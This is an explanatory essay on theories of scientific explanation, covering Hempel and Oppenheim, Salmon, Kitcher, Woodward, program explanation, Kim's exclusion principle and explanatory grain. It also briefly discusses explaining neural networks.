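# Is there a single correct standard of explanation across the sciences and machine learning?

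## What is a standard of explanation, and what would it mean for there to be only one?

A scientific explanation is an answer to the question of why something happened, or why it happens regularly. Biologists explain why the dinosaurs died out, and economists explain why monopolies charge more than competing firms do. Since the 1940s philosophers have argued about what separates a correct explanation from an incorrect one, and from a description that is accurate but explains nothing. A *standard of explanation* is a rule for deciding when a proposed explanation is correct, or better than another. *Explanatory monism* is the view that one theory or standard covers all correct explanations. Several views called pluralism oppose monism, or seem to. Researchers who study trained machine learning models also offer explanations and disagree about which of them are right.

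*Causal Explanation*, a 1986 essay by the philosopher David Lewis, uses the example of a car crash. The road was icy, one tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, and another car was coming round a blind corner. A physicist might explain the crash by the low friction between rubber and ice, a physiologist by the effect of alcohol on reaction times, and a psychologist by the upbringing that made the driver reckless. If everything they say is true, is one of them right and the others wrong?

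Lewis thinks that people who each single out a different item as "the cause" of the crash disagree only about which part of its causal history matters most for their inquiry. That history includes the tyre, the drink and the upbringing, along with much that nobody would bother to mention, such as the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis seems right about the crash. But somebody who explained it by the number on the licence plate would be wrong, even if the number were accurate. A standard of explanation is a general account of what explanations by the tyre, the drink or the upbringing have that this one lacks.

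### Explanandum, explanans and contrast

The terms *explanandum* and *explanans* come from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948). The explanandum is what is to be explained, here the crash, and the explanans is whatever someone cites to explain it, such as the ice. Hempel and Oppenheim applied both terms to sentences, so their explanandum would be the sentence describing the crash, but the difference matters little here. A *why-question* names an explanandum and asks for an explanans. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) defines a scientific explanation as an answer to a why-question, but only as a first approximation, since people also ask for explanations of how something works.

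Why-questions are often less definite than they look, because a good answer depends on which alternatives are being contrasted with what happened. These alternatives are the question's *contrast class*. Lewis explains his 1979 visit to Melbourne by saying that Monash University invited him. He also likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, and this was among the causes of the trip. But it would be a bad answer to the question why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because it would equally have been among the causes of a trip to any of those. Similarly, when a drunk driver with a bald tyre crashes on an icy road, someone might ask why this car crashed rather than the others on the same road that night. The drink and the tyre answer that question, but the ice doesn't, since every driver had to cope with it. If the question is instead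 why the driver crashed that night rather than on other nights of drunken driving, the ice is a good answer, because the tyre was just as bald on those nights.

A questioner who changes the contrast changes the explanandum but not the standard of explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, even quite traditional theories can accept contrast classes, because a contrast only specifies more exactly what someone wants explained. Those theories would be in trouble if the correctness of an explanans still varied with people's interests after the explanandum, including its contrast, had been fully specified.

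### Four theories

Hempel and Oppenheim's own standard is deduction from laws. Their example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops a little and then shoots up, because the glass warms and expands first, giving the mercury more room, and then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. The explanans consists of the particular conditions (a glass tube partly full of mercury, hot water) and general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. For the explanation to be sound, the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, the derivation must need the laws, and the explanans must be testable by observation and true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". On this model, we understand an event once we see that, given the laws and the circumstances,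 it was to be expected. Someone who had made the same argument beforehand could have predicted the event. This standard is demanding. Hempel and Oppenheim regard "the car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed" as incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

Hempel and Oppenheim had treated explanations as arguments. In a 1984 book, Wesley Salmon based explanation on physical processes instead. For Salmon, a process is causal if it can carry a mark. A baseball scuffed in flight carries the scuff along with it. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a distortion made at one point in its outline, say by a second object in the light, disappears unless someone keeps renewing it. A causal interaction occurs when two causal processes meet and each leaves the other altered, as when two cars dent each other. To explain an event is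 to trace the processes and interactions that led up to it and that constitute it. However, tracing them does not show which properties are relevant to the outcome. Christopher Hitchcock pointed out in 1995 that a billiard ball carries a smudge of chalk from the cue just as it carries momentum, but only the momentum explains where the next ball goes. Salmon conceded in 1997 that tracing processes is not enough by itself, and proposed adding facts about which factors change the probability of the outcome.

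A third theory, which Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 and Philip Kitcher developed, is that to explain is to unify. Newton brought falling bodies and orbiting planets under one set of principles, and that seems to be an explanatory achievement beyond getting the orbits right. Kitcher makes this more precise with argument patterns, which are templates for derivations, with blanks and instructions for filling them in. Science explains better when it derives more conclusions from fewer patterns, and when those patterns put tighter limits on what may fill the blanks. A derivation is a good explanation if it follows a pattern from the set that best unifies what scientists accept at the time. So we can assess an explanation only by comparing it with whole systems of other explanations. Salmon starts from causes, but Kitcher holds that our judgements about causes are by-products of our efforts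 to unify.

James Woodward's theory, from 2003, is the one closest to laboratory practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets it out as follows. One quantity causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second (or its probability), where an intervention is a manipulation that affects the second quantity only by way of the first. A well-run randomised experiment is the model case. An explanation needs a generalisation that holds under at least some interventions, together with the actual starting values. From these we must be able to work out how the explanandum would have differed had the values been different. Hooke's law for a spring, F = −kx, gives the restoring force F for a stretch x, so we can use it to work out what the force would have been for other stretches. It fails once someone pulls the spring so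 far that it breaks, which makes it a poor candidate for a law of nature. It can still explain the force, because Woodward does not require explanations to use laws.

An example from Salmon shows why the requirement is useful. All males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant; John Jones is male and regularly takes them; so John Jones fails to get pregnant. This is a valid deduction from something very like a law, but it doesn't explain why Jones fails to get pregnant. On Woodward's theory, it fails as an explanation because Jones still wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped taking the pills. However, the theory covers only causal explanation and leaves open whether there are other kinds, so it is a more modest candidate for the single standard than the other three.

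### The flagpole and its shadow

These theories agree about a great many cases, which makes it tempting to treat them as four descriptions of one thing. The best-known case on which they come apart involves a flagpole of height h that casts a shadow of length s on level ground while the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so

s = h / tan θ.

When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long. We can deduce that length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction seems to explain why the shadow is that long. But we can also use h = s tan θ to deduce the pole's height h from the shadow's length s, the sun's angle θ and the same law. The premises of this second deduction are true and testable, the derivation needs the law, and the conclusion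 follows. By Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, the shadow's length therefore explains the pole's height as well as the pole's height explains the shadow's length.

Almost nobody accepts that a shadow's length explains the height of the pole that casts it. Salmon argues that only the derivation from pole to shadow explains anything, because the pole causes the shadow and not the reverse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* attributes the split to the fact that Hempel's theory deals only in logical form, while Salmon's requires real processes. Both derivations have the same logical form, but the physical process runs only from pole to shadow.

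The fact that shadows do not cause flagpoles does not by itself refute the deductive standard. Salmon (1990) noted that Hempel and Oppenheim had at first casually identified their pattern with causal explanation, but that Hempel later argued emphatically that causality plays no crucial role in scientific explanation. Someone who holds that later view can accept the point about shadows and consider it irrelevant. The judgement that the shadow does not explain the pole's height does count against Hempel. People make that judgement before they have any theory of explanation, and it also follows from other theories on different grounds. It follows directly from Woodward's test, because sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a floodlight leaves the pole unchanged.

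Kitcher argues that a pole's shadow doesn't explain its height, and he does so without mentioning causes. We already explain the dimensions of poles, mountains and stars by how they originated and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derived dimensions from shadows would give us more patterns but no new conclusions. Replacing the first pattern with it would lose conclusions, because many objects cast no usable shadow. The argument is ingenious but may not generalise. Eric Barnes objected in 1992 that Newtonian mechanics lets us derive the present positions of the planets from their future ones just as economically as the future ones from the present. Counting patterns then gives no reason to prefer explanations that run forwards in time, the only kind most people would accept.

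On the flagpole, three of the theories conflict with the deductive one, each for a different reason. A monist will say that the deductive standard is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete. Someone else might instead say that the backward derivation is correct by Hempel's standard and incorrect by Salmon's, and that there is nothing more to find out. That is a much stronger pluralism than the one the car crash suggested.

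### Three claims called pluralism

*Pluralism about explanations* is the view that one fact can have several correct explanations at once. The crash is a good argument for it, and almost everyone already accepts it. *Pluralism about kinds* is the view that explanations rest on several different relations, such as causal and mathematical ones, with no single relation common to all. *Pluralism about standards* is the view that an explanation can be correct by one standard and incorrect by another, with neither standard privileged. Writers easily make the mistake of moving from the first view to the second, or from the second to the third.

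An event can have many correct explanations without there being many kinds of explanation. On Lewis's account, the crash has any number of correct explanations, all of one kind, because to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. Lewis applies this even to a case that seems non-causal. A collapsing star stops collapsing, not because anything pushes back, but because any denser state would violate the Pauli exclusion principle, a rule of quantum physics about which states particles can share. Lewis replies that this explanation gives negative causal information, since it tells us that the stopping had no causes beyond those of the collapse itself. A thesis that covers this case may seem able to fit any case, but it is consistent. That is enough to show that someone can accept many correct explanations for every event and still hold that they all rest on one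 relation.

Suppose Lewis is wrong and there are several kinds of explanation. A shop assistant tries to arrange 23 jars in three equal rows and fails. The explanation seems to be that 23 is not divisible by three, which is a fact of arithmetic and not a cause. Suppose also that this explanation and the explanation of the crash rest on unrelated relations. The two kinds may then have different rules, but that would not make correctness relative, because each explanation would still get a single verdict. Citing a bald tyre to explain the crash is wrong if the tyre was new, and citing clumsiness to explain the failure with the jars is wrong because even the most careful person would have failed.

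Monism would still be false in such a world. Shaheen (2017) describes explanatory monism as the view that all explanations are similar enough, in substance, for an adequate general account of explanation as such. A list with one rule for crashes and another for jars is not such an account. So there could fail to be a single correct standard in two ways. There might be several standards, each absolute within its own domain. Or there might be several standards for the same domain that conflict over whether the same explanans explains the same explanandum, with none of them better than the others.

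That last possibility is pluralism about standards, and disagreement alone does not establish it. Astronomers once disagreed about whether the earth moves, but that does not show that each side was right by its own standard. A pluralist about standards has to give a reason to think that neither side of a dispute like the one over the flagpole could be mistaken. The best-known attempt is Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory, on which the context of a question determines what counts as a relevant answer.

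### Correct, useful, easy to grasp

People judge explanations on many things besides correctness, and some apparent conflicts between standards are only conflicts between these other merits. Lewis lists several ways an act of explaining can go wrong. The information may be false, or it may be true but too thin, already known to the listener, about a part of the causal history the listener does not care about, or too jumbled to follow. Only falsehood makes the explanation incorrect. If someone uses the equations of general relativity to explain why starlight bends near the sun, the explanation may satisfy a physicist and mean nothing to a listener who does not know the mathematics, but it is equally correct for both.

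Hempel and Oppenheim similarly distinguish correctness from good evidence. Suppose that scientists accept an explanation on strong evidence and that later evidence shows the explanans to be false. They think it would go against ordinary usage to say that the explanation was correct and then stopped being so. In their view, we would say that it had once been probable but had never been correct.

An account can also be useful without being correct. Engineers rely on Newtonian physics, even though it breaks down at very large and very small scales. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare this to a common practice in machine learning, where researchers fit a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one and call the simple model an explanation. The simple model can help an expert who knows where it holds and where it fails, but it can mislead a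 layperson who takes it as an account of how the complicated model works. Whether it is still a correct explanation depends on the explanandum. It may, for example, correctly explain a few decisions within a narrow range.

### What a neural network is

The complicated model in such cases is often a neural network, which is a mathematical function made up of many small units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing any negative number with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6, so the activation is 0.4. If the second weight were −0.5 instead, the sum would be −0.5 and the activation would be zero. The units are arranged in layers. Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the output,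 such as a label for a photograph or a probability for each possible next word.

Designers set the weights by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. In the basic case that Räz describes, they start from a collection of examples with known answers, such as photographs of animals labelled with the right names. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the network's outputs and those answers. Afterwards the designers test the network on photographs that were not used in training. If it does well on these too, training has succeeded, without anyone having decided what any particular weight is for.

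Anyone who has a neural network's files can read every weight exactly and record every activation for any input, which is far more access than scientists have to brains or economies. Mittelstadt and colleagues warned in 2019 that models with millions of interdependent values may be too complex for people to comprehend, and large language models now have hundreds of billions of weights. Size is only part of the difficulty. Suppose that a network labels a photograph of a fox "dog". The complete record of weights and activations contains every step of arithmetic from the pixels to the label, so a patient enough reader could derive the label from it and still be unable to say why it was "dog" rather than "fox". The record doesn't identify which steps mattered, or match them to anything in the picture, such as the ears or the snow in the background. It also doesn't show why training settled on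 these weights.

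## How can a property explain an effect that it does not produce?

When a square peg won't go into a round hole of the same width, people say that it won't go in because it is square. Molecules at the corners of the peg keep it out by pressing against molecules at the rim of the hole, but the explanation doesn't mention them. The explanation is clearly a good one, yet it is hard to see why if squareness does none of the pressing. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit take up this puzzle in *Program Explanation: A General Perspective* (1990). They had encountered it two years earlier in psychology, where people explain behaviour by beliefs and desires although neurons move the muscles. They answer that a property can be relevant to an effect without helping to produce it.

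### Four assumptions

Jackson and Pettit call a property *causally efficacious* if the effect occurs, at least in part, in virtue of that property. When a red brick breaks a window, the brick's mass and speed are efficacious and its colour is not. *Causal relevance* is a looser notion. A property is causally relevant to an effect if it has whatever connection to the effect a causal explanation requires. The puzzle comes from four assumptions, each of them plausible by itself:

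- A causal explanation has to cite a causally relevant property of whatever it names as the cause.
- A property that is efficacious in producing an effect is relevant to that effect.
- A property is not efficacious if it depends on some other property in a way that meets three conditions, given below.
- Only efficacious properties are relevant.

The three conditions concern a property F, which somebody has cited to explain an effect, and a different property G. F is not efficacious if

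1. F could be efficacious only if G is,
2. F does not help to produce G, and
3. F does not combine with G to produce the effect.

All three conditions must hold, because a property that depends on another often still helps produce the effect. Flipping a switch lights a lamp only if the current does, but flipping the switch produces the current, so it is an earlier link in the same causal chain. If two people push a car that neither could move alone, each push moves the car only if the other does, but the pushes combine to move it. A property that meets all three conditions neither produces the other property nor combines with it to produce the effect.

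A peg's squareness meets Jackson and Pettit's conditions for a property that is not efficacious. They take the example from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a rigid cube one inch on each side and a round hole one inch across. The diagonal of the peg's face is √2 inches, or about 1.41, so the corners overlap the rim. The peg's molecules are placed and bound together so that they resist the rim where it overlaps the corners. Squareness could help to keep the peg out only if this molecular arrangement does. Squareness doesn't produce the arrangement, since the peg isn't square before its molecules are arranged that way. Nor does it add a push of its own to those of the molecules. So squareness is not efficacious. If only efficacious properties are relevant, and explanations must cite relevant properties, then "because it is square" does not explain why the peg stays out.

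The same reasoning rules out nearly every property that people cite in explanations outside physics. A glass's fragility has effects only if its molecular structure does, and a belief has effects only if some brain state does. The lower-level property will usually be ruled out too, because it depends on a still lower one. Only the properties of basic physics would be left, so biologists, psychologists and economists would never have explained anything.

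The four assumptions would rule out even some explanations in physics. Suppose a piece of uranium gives off radiation during some period, and a physicist explains this by saying that some of its atoms decayed. Having some atoms that decay is a property of the sample. But the radiation came from the decay of particular atoms, and the property of having *some* decaying atoms neither produced those decays nor added anything to them. By the three conditions the property is not efficacious, so under the four assumptions the physicist has explained nothing. This seems absurd, and I don't think anybody would accept it to save the assumptions, so we have to reject one of them.

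### Ensuring instead of producing

Jackson and Pettit give up the assumption that only efficacious properties are relevant. If B and D decay in a sample of just four atoms, A, B, C and D, their decay produces the radiation. The more general property, that at least one atom decays, produces nothing in addition. But if a sample has that property, it must contain an atom whose decay gives off radiation. Fifteen combinations of decaying atoms would give the sample this property, and radiation would have followed from any of them. The general property is relevant because its presence *ensures* that an efficacious property is present, without determining which one.

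A *process explanation* cites the efficacious property, as in "B and D decayed". A *program explanation* cites a higher-level property whose presence ensures that some efficacious property is present, as in "some of the atoms decayed". The name comes from computing. A program for sorting names ensures that the list will end up in alphabetical order, but electrical events in the machine do all the reordering. On another computer, different electrical events would produce the same list. It would be odd to deny that the list is in order because of the program, even though the program is not a further electrical event acting on the others.

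To explain an effect it does not produce, a higher-level property must do more than accompany the property that produces it. *Beyond Program Explanation* (Macdonald and Macdonald 2007) quotes a stricter definition from Pettit's 1993 book *The Common Mind*. Any instance of the higher-level property must non-causally ensure that some lower-level property is present. The lower-level properties that could fill this role, or most of them, must be of a sort that generally produces such an effect in the circumstances. The one actually present must produce the effect. The decay of some atoms meets all three conditions. The redness of the brick does not, because although a red brick must have some surface chemistry that makes it red, surface chemistry of that sort doesn't generally break windows.

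### How the history went and how it might have gone

A program explanation is more than a vague process explanation, because it includes information about how the causal history might have gone. The process explanation describes only the actual history, in which B and D decayed. Anyone who knows this can infer that some atoms decayed, but not that the decay of other atoms would have had the same effect, since B and D might have been special. The program explanation supplies this missing information: the sample would still have given off radiation if different atoms had decayed. Similarly, someone could trace every force between the peg and the rim without realising that turning the peg a few degrees, or carving it from a different rigid material, would make no difference.

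Jackson and Pettit allow one exception, the fragile glass. A glass is fragile if it has some property that makes it break when struck. If we know that this glass broke when struck because of its molecular structure, we already know that it was fragile. The glass would also have broken with any other structure that makes glasses break when struck, but this is true by the definition of fragility, so we learn nothing about glass from it. With uranium, it is a fact about the world, which might have been otherwise, that the decay of A would have had the same effect as the decay of B. The lower-level explanation therefore makes the higher-level one redundant for the glass, but not for the uranium or the peg.

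One objection is that somebody who knew everything would not need program explanations. Alexander Miller considered using them to defend moral realism against the charge that moral properties explain nothing, but concluded that somebody with unlimited knowledge could do without moral program explanations. *Moral realism and program explanation* (2007) replies that Miller's argument is inadequate. At least for the uranium, the objection seems to prove little. Somebody who knew all the laws and the position of every atom could certainly work out what would have happened if A had decayed instead. But that is the information that the program explanation contains and the process explanation lacks, and it is still relevant even if they can work it out for themselves.

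### Causes in their own right

Critics have objected most to the word "ensures". Macdonald and Macdonald point out that a running computer program causes electrical states, so the analogy suggests a causal relation where Jackson and Pettit need a non-causal one. The Macdonalds argue that if an instance of the higher-level property and an instance of the lower-level property are two separate things, it is mysterious how one could guarantee the other without causing it. If the two instances are the same thing, there is no mystery, but the higher-level instance then does whatever the lower-level instance does, and so is efficacious after all. They prefer this second view, on which a person's thinking of Vienna, for instance, is a single event with both a mental and a physical property. Pettit had objected that this makes a belief relevant only because it is a certain neural state, and not because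 it is that belief.

The mystery is more serious in some examples than in others. If some atoms decayed, it follows logically that particular atoms did, and the peg's corners overlap the rim as a matter of geometry. The case of beliefs is harder, because logic does not guarantee that whatever brain state realises a belief will tend to cause the matching action, and it would be a huge coincidence if all such states happened to do so. Pettit answers that evolution, and perhaps culture, designed us that way. Macdonald and Macdonald reply that natural selection favours properties for their effects, so it is strange to appeal to selection while denying that beliefs have any effects.

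They also object that, on several well-regarded theories of causation, the higher-level property is itself a cause. Woodward's test is the clearest example. If we intervene on the peg's shape by filing its corners until it is round, the peg goes in. On that test, squareness is a cause of the peg's staying out, so we don't need a special category of properties that are relevant without being efficacious.

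List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, go further and argue that the higher-level property is sometimes a cause when the lower-level one is not. On their account, F makes a difference to G if, in all relevantly similar situations, G is present when F is and absent when F is absent. In an example they borrow from Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at all red things and nothing else pecks at a crimson target. The target's being red makes a difference to the pecking, but its being crimson doesn't, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target.

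List and Menzies find the same pattern in work by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, who recorded from individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes intentions to reach for things. A computer program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy. It used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing give the same average. So if a monkey had been in a slightly different neural state that realised the same intention, it would have made the same reach. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, rather than the exact pattern of firing, caused the reach. They don't think the higher-level property is always the cause, so the level has to be worked out case by case. If the pigeon's trainer had rewarded it only for pecking at crimson, then crimson would be the cause rather than red.

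Jackson and Pettit argue against treating higher-level properties as causes. The lower-level property *screens off* the higher-level one, because once the glass has its molecular structure and something strikes it, fragility contributes nothing more to the breaking. They also argue that treating fragility as a cause leads to a regress. If fragility counts as efficacious because the glass wouldn't have broken without it, then so does *meta-fragility*, the property of having some property, such as fragility, that makes the glass break when struck. The same reasoning applies to meta-meta-fragility and so on, and it seems ridiculous that infinitely many properties should be efficacious in breaking one glass.

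Interventionists (Woodward and those who follow his theory) can reverse the point about screening off, because a higher-level property can also screen off lower-level details. Woodward notes in *Downward Causation and Levels* that, given the temperature of a gas in a closed container, further facts about the energies of individual molecules make almost no difference to its pressure. *Autonomy generalised* uses this reversal to build a general account of the independence of higher-level sciences. The account allows this independence to be partial, so that some lower-level details still matter when others do not.

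The test that seemed to show that fragility is idle is also flawed. To find out whether fragility makes a difference beyond that made by the molecular structure, we would have to keep the structure fixed and remove the fragility. We can't, because under the actual laws of nature any glass with that structure is fragile. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that the usual arguments against higher-level causes rest on mistakes of this kind about what to hold fixed. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, spells out the underlying rule that two variables belong in the same causal model only if they can be set independently, which variables for a higher-level property and the property that necessitates it cannot be. He concludes that interventionism, in its best formulation, does allow higher-level properties to be causes, but that defending this result exposes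 a weakness in interventionism.

The regress is also less worrying than it looks if being a cause only means making a difference. Meta-fragility is present exactly when fragility is, so anyone who accepts both has counted the same pattern of dependence twice. Interventionists don't require each cause to act separately on the glass, which is what would make infinitely many causes alarming.

Jackson and Pettit seem to have something like pushes in mind, and part of this dispute is about the word "cause". For them, an efficacious property is one that produces the effect. Kim similarly thinks of causation as production, and List and Menzies complain that nobody has explained what production is. If it only means that the effect reliably follows, then the pills in Salmon's example produce John Jones's failure to get pregnant. This complaint is fair, but their own account has an odd result in the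 uranium case. That B and D both decayed makes no difference to whether there was radiation, since B alone would have been enough. So on their account, the decay of these two atoms did not cause the radiation, even though all of it came from them. It is hard to believe that this is the whole truth about causation, and it seems to leave out production, however obscure that idea is.

Both sides accept that squareness explains why the peg stays out and that the decay of some atoms explains the radiation. They disagree about why these explanations are correct, that is, about how to state the standard that the explanations meet.

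### Kim's objection

In 1998 the philosopher Jaegwon Kim wrote that Jackson and Pettit's program explanation "does not substantially differ" from *supervenient causation*, a view he had long defended. One set of properties *supervenes* on another if there can be no difference in the first without some difference in the second. Suppose that a man's fear supervenes on a state of his brain, and his trembling on a state of his muscles. If the brain state causes the muscle state, then, for Kim, the fear is a supervenient cause of the trembling. On this view, all the real causing happens at the level of the brain and muscles, and by citing the fear we at best convey some information about it. *Causal Explanation in the Special Sciences* (Demeter 2002) reports that Jackson agreed with Kim's comparison.

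Demeter thinks they were both wrong. One of his reasons concerns beliefs. Putnam had imagined a planet where a different liquid takes the place of water. Somebody there whose brain was in exactly the same state as yours would be thinking about that liquid, while you were thinking about water. What people believe therefore depends partly on their surroundings. Jackson and Pettit accept this, and they first devised program explanation to show how such beliefs could still explain behaviour. Kim's mental properties, by contrast, supervene only on what is inside the person. This is a real disagreement, but it is mainly about minds, and it leaves open whether the two views differ over pegs and uranium.

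I think supervenient causation differs from program explanation, as a pigeon that pecks only at crimson shows. The target's crimson color guarantees that it is red and causes the movements that make up the pecking. Kim's definition requires only this, so the target's redness is a supervenient cause of the pecking. But redness does not program for the pecking, because most shades of red would not have made this pigeon peck. Unlike supervenient causation, which depends only on what the actual lower-level property did, program explanation also depends on what the alternatives would have done.

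Demeter also argues that Kim is committed to a lowest level of causes, although Kim sometimes denied it. If higher-level causes get all their power from lower-level ones, that power must originate at some lowest level. Jackson and Pettit don't need a lowest level. They allow the distinction between process and program explanations to be relative to a chosen level, partly because we can so rarely identify the efficacious properties of basic physics. Suppose that a loss of confidence explains a run on a bank. Relative to that explanation, the fears of individual depositors are the process. Relative to what went on in the depositors' brains, the same fears only program for the withdrawals. Choosing a different level changes whether an explanation counts as process or program, but not whether it is correct, so citing the depositors' fear would be a mistake at any level if they were not afraid.

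The disagreement that matters most for pluralism is over a principle of Kim's that Demeter calls explanatory exclusion. According to Kim, an event can have only one complete and independent causal explanation. Any other must be part of it, reducible to it or otherwise dependent on it, except in rare cases where two separate causes would each have been enough, as when two bullets hit the same victim at once. On this view, once we have the full molecular story about the peg, the explanation by its shape adds nothing. This is plausible as a claim about production, since the molecules do all the pressing, but it does not by itself show that the shape explains nothing. Somebody who has only the molecular story has not learned that every other rigid peg of that size and shape would also have stuck. Kim could call this useful information about the causes but not an explanation. To justify that,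 Kim would have to show that explanations concern only what produced an effect. Jackson and Pettit gave up that assumption because it would have left the physicist in the uranium example unable to give an explanation.

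## Is a more detailed explanation always a better one?

On Kim's principle, an event can have only one complete causal explanation. Many people hold a milder view. They would grant that the peg's shape explains why it stays out, but they think the molecular explanation is better and that we cite the shape only because describing the molecules is too much work. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) argues against this milder view, mainly as it occurs in social science.

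The *grain* of an explanation is the amount of detail it gives about the mechanism that produced the outcome. Many people assume that, other things being equal, finer grain is better. The social theorist Jon Elster, who tried to rebuild Marx's theories on the choices of individuals, wrote that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself". Michael Taylor, a political theorist writing about revolutions, held that a good explanation should be as fine-grained as possible.

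Elster also wanted detail because it protects us from mistaking a correlation for a cause. If church attendance falls as cities grow, city life may be emptying the churches, or rising incomes may be causing both trends. Tracing the steps in between is a good way to find out which. But this is only a reason to think that detail gives us better evidence for an explanation. It doesn't show that a more detailed explanation is better than a less detailed one when we know both are true, which is the claim in dispute.

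An explanation can become finer in two ways. *Close grain* fills gaps in time. If a driver drank at nine and crashed at eleven, we can add that the alcohol slowed the driver's reactions, so the driver braked late. *Small grain* describes smaller parts, such as the driver's nerve cells instead of the driver, or the members of a social class instead of the class. Filling a gap in time usually loses nothing, because we can add the slow reactions and still mention the drink. Moving to smaller parts is riskier, because it replaces one description with another and may lose something the first description captured.

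### What the finer explanation leaves out

The argument for small grain that Jackson and Pettit examine has three steps:

1. To explain an event is to give information about its causal history.
2. An explanation of smaller grain gives more information about that history.
3. So an explanation of smaller grain is a better explanation.

Jackson and Pettit accept the first step, which is Lewis's account of explanation, but reject the second. The second looks almost trivial, since someone who knows what every molecule did surely knows more about what happened than someone who knows only the temperature. However, they think there are two kinds of information about a causal history, and that describing smaller parts gives us more of one kind but less of the other.

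Suppose someone heats water in a sealed glass flask until it boils, and the flask cracks. One explanation is that the water was boiling. A more detailed one is that a particular molecule, A, hit the glass with enough momentum to break a bond in it. (A real flask cracks under the combined pressure of countless impacts, but the simplification does no harm.) From the more detailed explanation we learn that A broke the glass, rather than B or C, and so which of many possible causal histories was the actual one. This information is *contrastive*, but it contrasts causal histories, whereas a contrast class consists of alternatives to the outcome.

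The coarser explanation shows what the actual history has in common with many others that would have ended the same way. Because the water was boiling, some molecule was almost certain to hit the glass hard enough to crack it, even if A had been elsewhere. We can't get this *comparative* information from the finer explanation alone because, as with the uranium atoms in the previous section, that explanation leaves open whether A was special.

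Jackson and Pettit apply the same distinction to unemployment and crime. Suppose that unemployment in a city doubles and burglaries rise. A fine-grained explanation describes particular people, say Smith and Jones, who lost their jobs at the shipyard, ran short of money and started breaking into houses. A coarser explanation cites the rise in unemployment. This is a program explanation, as defined in the previous section, because the rise in unemployment ensures that some people will have the motive and opportunity for burglary, without determining who they are. A mayor who knew only the fine-grained explanation might try to prevent the burglaries by getting Smith and Jones their jobs back at the expense of two other shipyard workers. If the coarser explanation is right, the same number of burglaries would still happen, but different people would commit them.

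Whether the coarser explanation is right depends on the facts. Perhaps Smith and Jones were unusually inclined to burglary, and crime would not have risen if the shipyard had sacked almost anyone else. In that case the biographies would explain the rise in crime, and the unemployment figures would be misleading. Even if the coarser explanation is right, a detective has good reason to prefer the biographies. This position, called ecumenism after the movement for cooperation between Christian churches, holds that each explanation gives information the other lacks and that neither is better overall.

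Bradley (2018), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues that we don't have to choose between the two kinds of information. In another of Jackson and Pettit's examples, a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, but a cough from anyone else would have been just as annoying. Bradley divides an explanation into a *basis*, which states the particular facts, and a *link*, a conditional connecting those facts to the explanandum. The most informative basis is "Bob coughed", since it entails that someone did. But a conditional is stronger when its "if" clause is easier to satisfy, so the most informative link is "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed", which covers everyone, rather than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", which covers only Bob. Bradley therefore puts Bob in the basis, leaves him out of the link, and concludes that more information always makes an explanation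 better.

This neat solution shows that the two kinds of information are compatible, but the second step of the argument for small grain still fails. Taking Bob out of the link gives us comparative information by making part of the explanation coarser. In the flask example too, even if the basis described every molecule, the link would still have to be about boiling water in general.

### Explaining why a pattern would survive

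In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Pettit (2000) later used a related idea to defend rational-choice theory, which applies economists' models to friendship, politics and other behaviour that has little to do with markets. The theory assumes that people care mostly about their own advantage. Pettit points out that people don't seem to think like this in most of their dealings with one another. They ask for favours in the name of loyalty or fair play, and telling a friend that helping you would be to their advantage could be a serious insult. Colleagues would ridicule an ethnographer who ignored this moral language. Everyone might be insincere, but then it would be miraculous that people can rely on one another as well as they do.

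If that is right, rational-choice theorists explain a great deal of behaviour by a mechanism that isn't there. Elster had compared explaining to opening a black box and showing the machinery inside, and here the box seems to be empty. Pettit replies that self-interest can explain why a pattern of behaviour is *resilient*, even if it explains neither how the pattern arose nor what keeps it going from day to day. Suppose people keep their promises out of decency, and doing so is also in their interest. They don't calculate their advantage while the two agree. If keeping promises began to harm their interests, they would notice and start to calculate. Pettit compares this standby cause to posts on either side of a ball rolling in a straight line. The posts never touch the ball, but they would put it back on course if something knocked it sideways.

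The same defence would help functional explanations in social science, which Elster had attacked. Durkheim, for example, explained religious rituals by saying that they promote social solidarity. Biologists can say that animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood, since natural selection favoured the animals whose hearts did so. Some economists similarly argue that competition weeds out firms that make decisions in unprofitable ways. There is no sign that most rituals were selected in this way. But if a society that began to lose its rituals would feel the loss of solidarity and revive them, their function explains why they are hard to get rid of.

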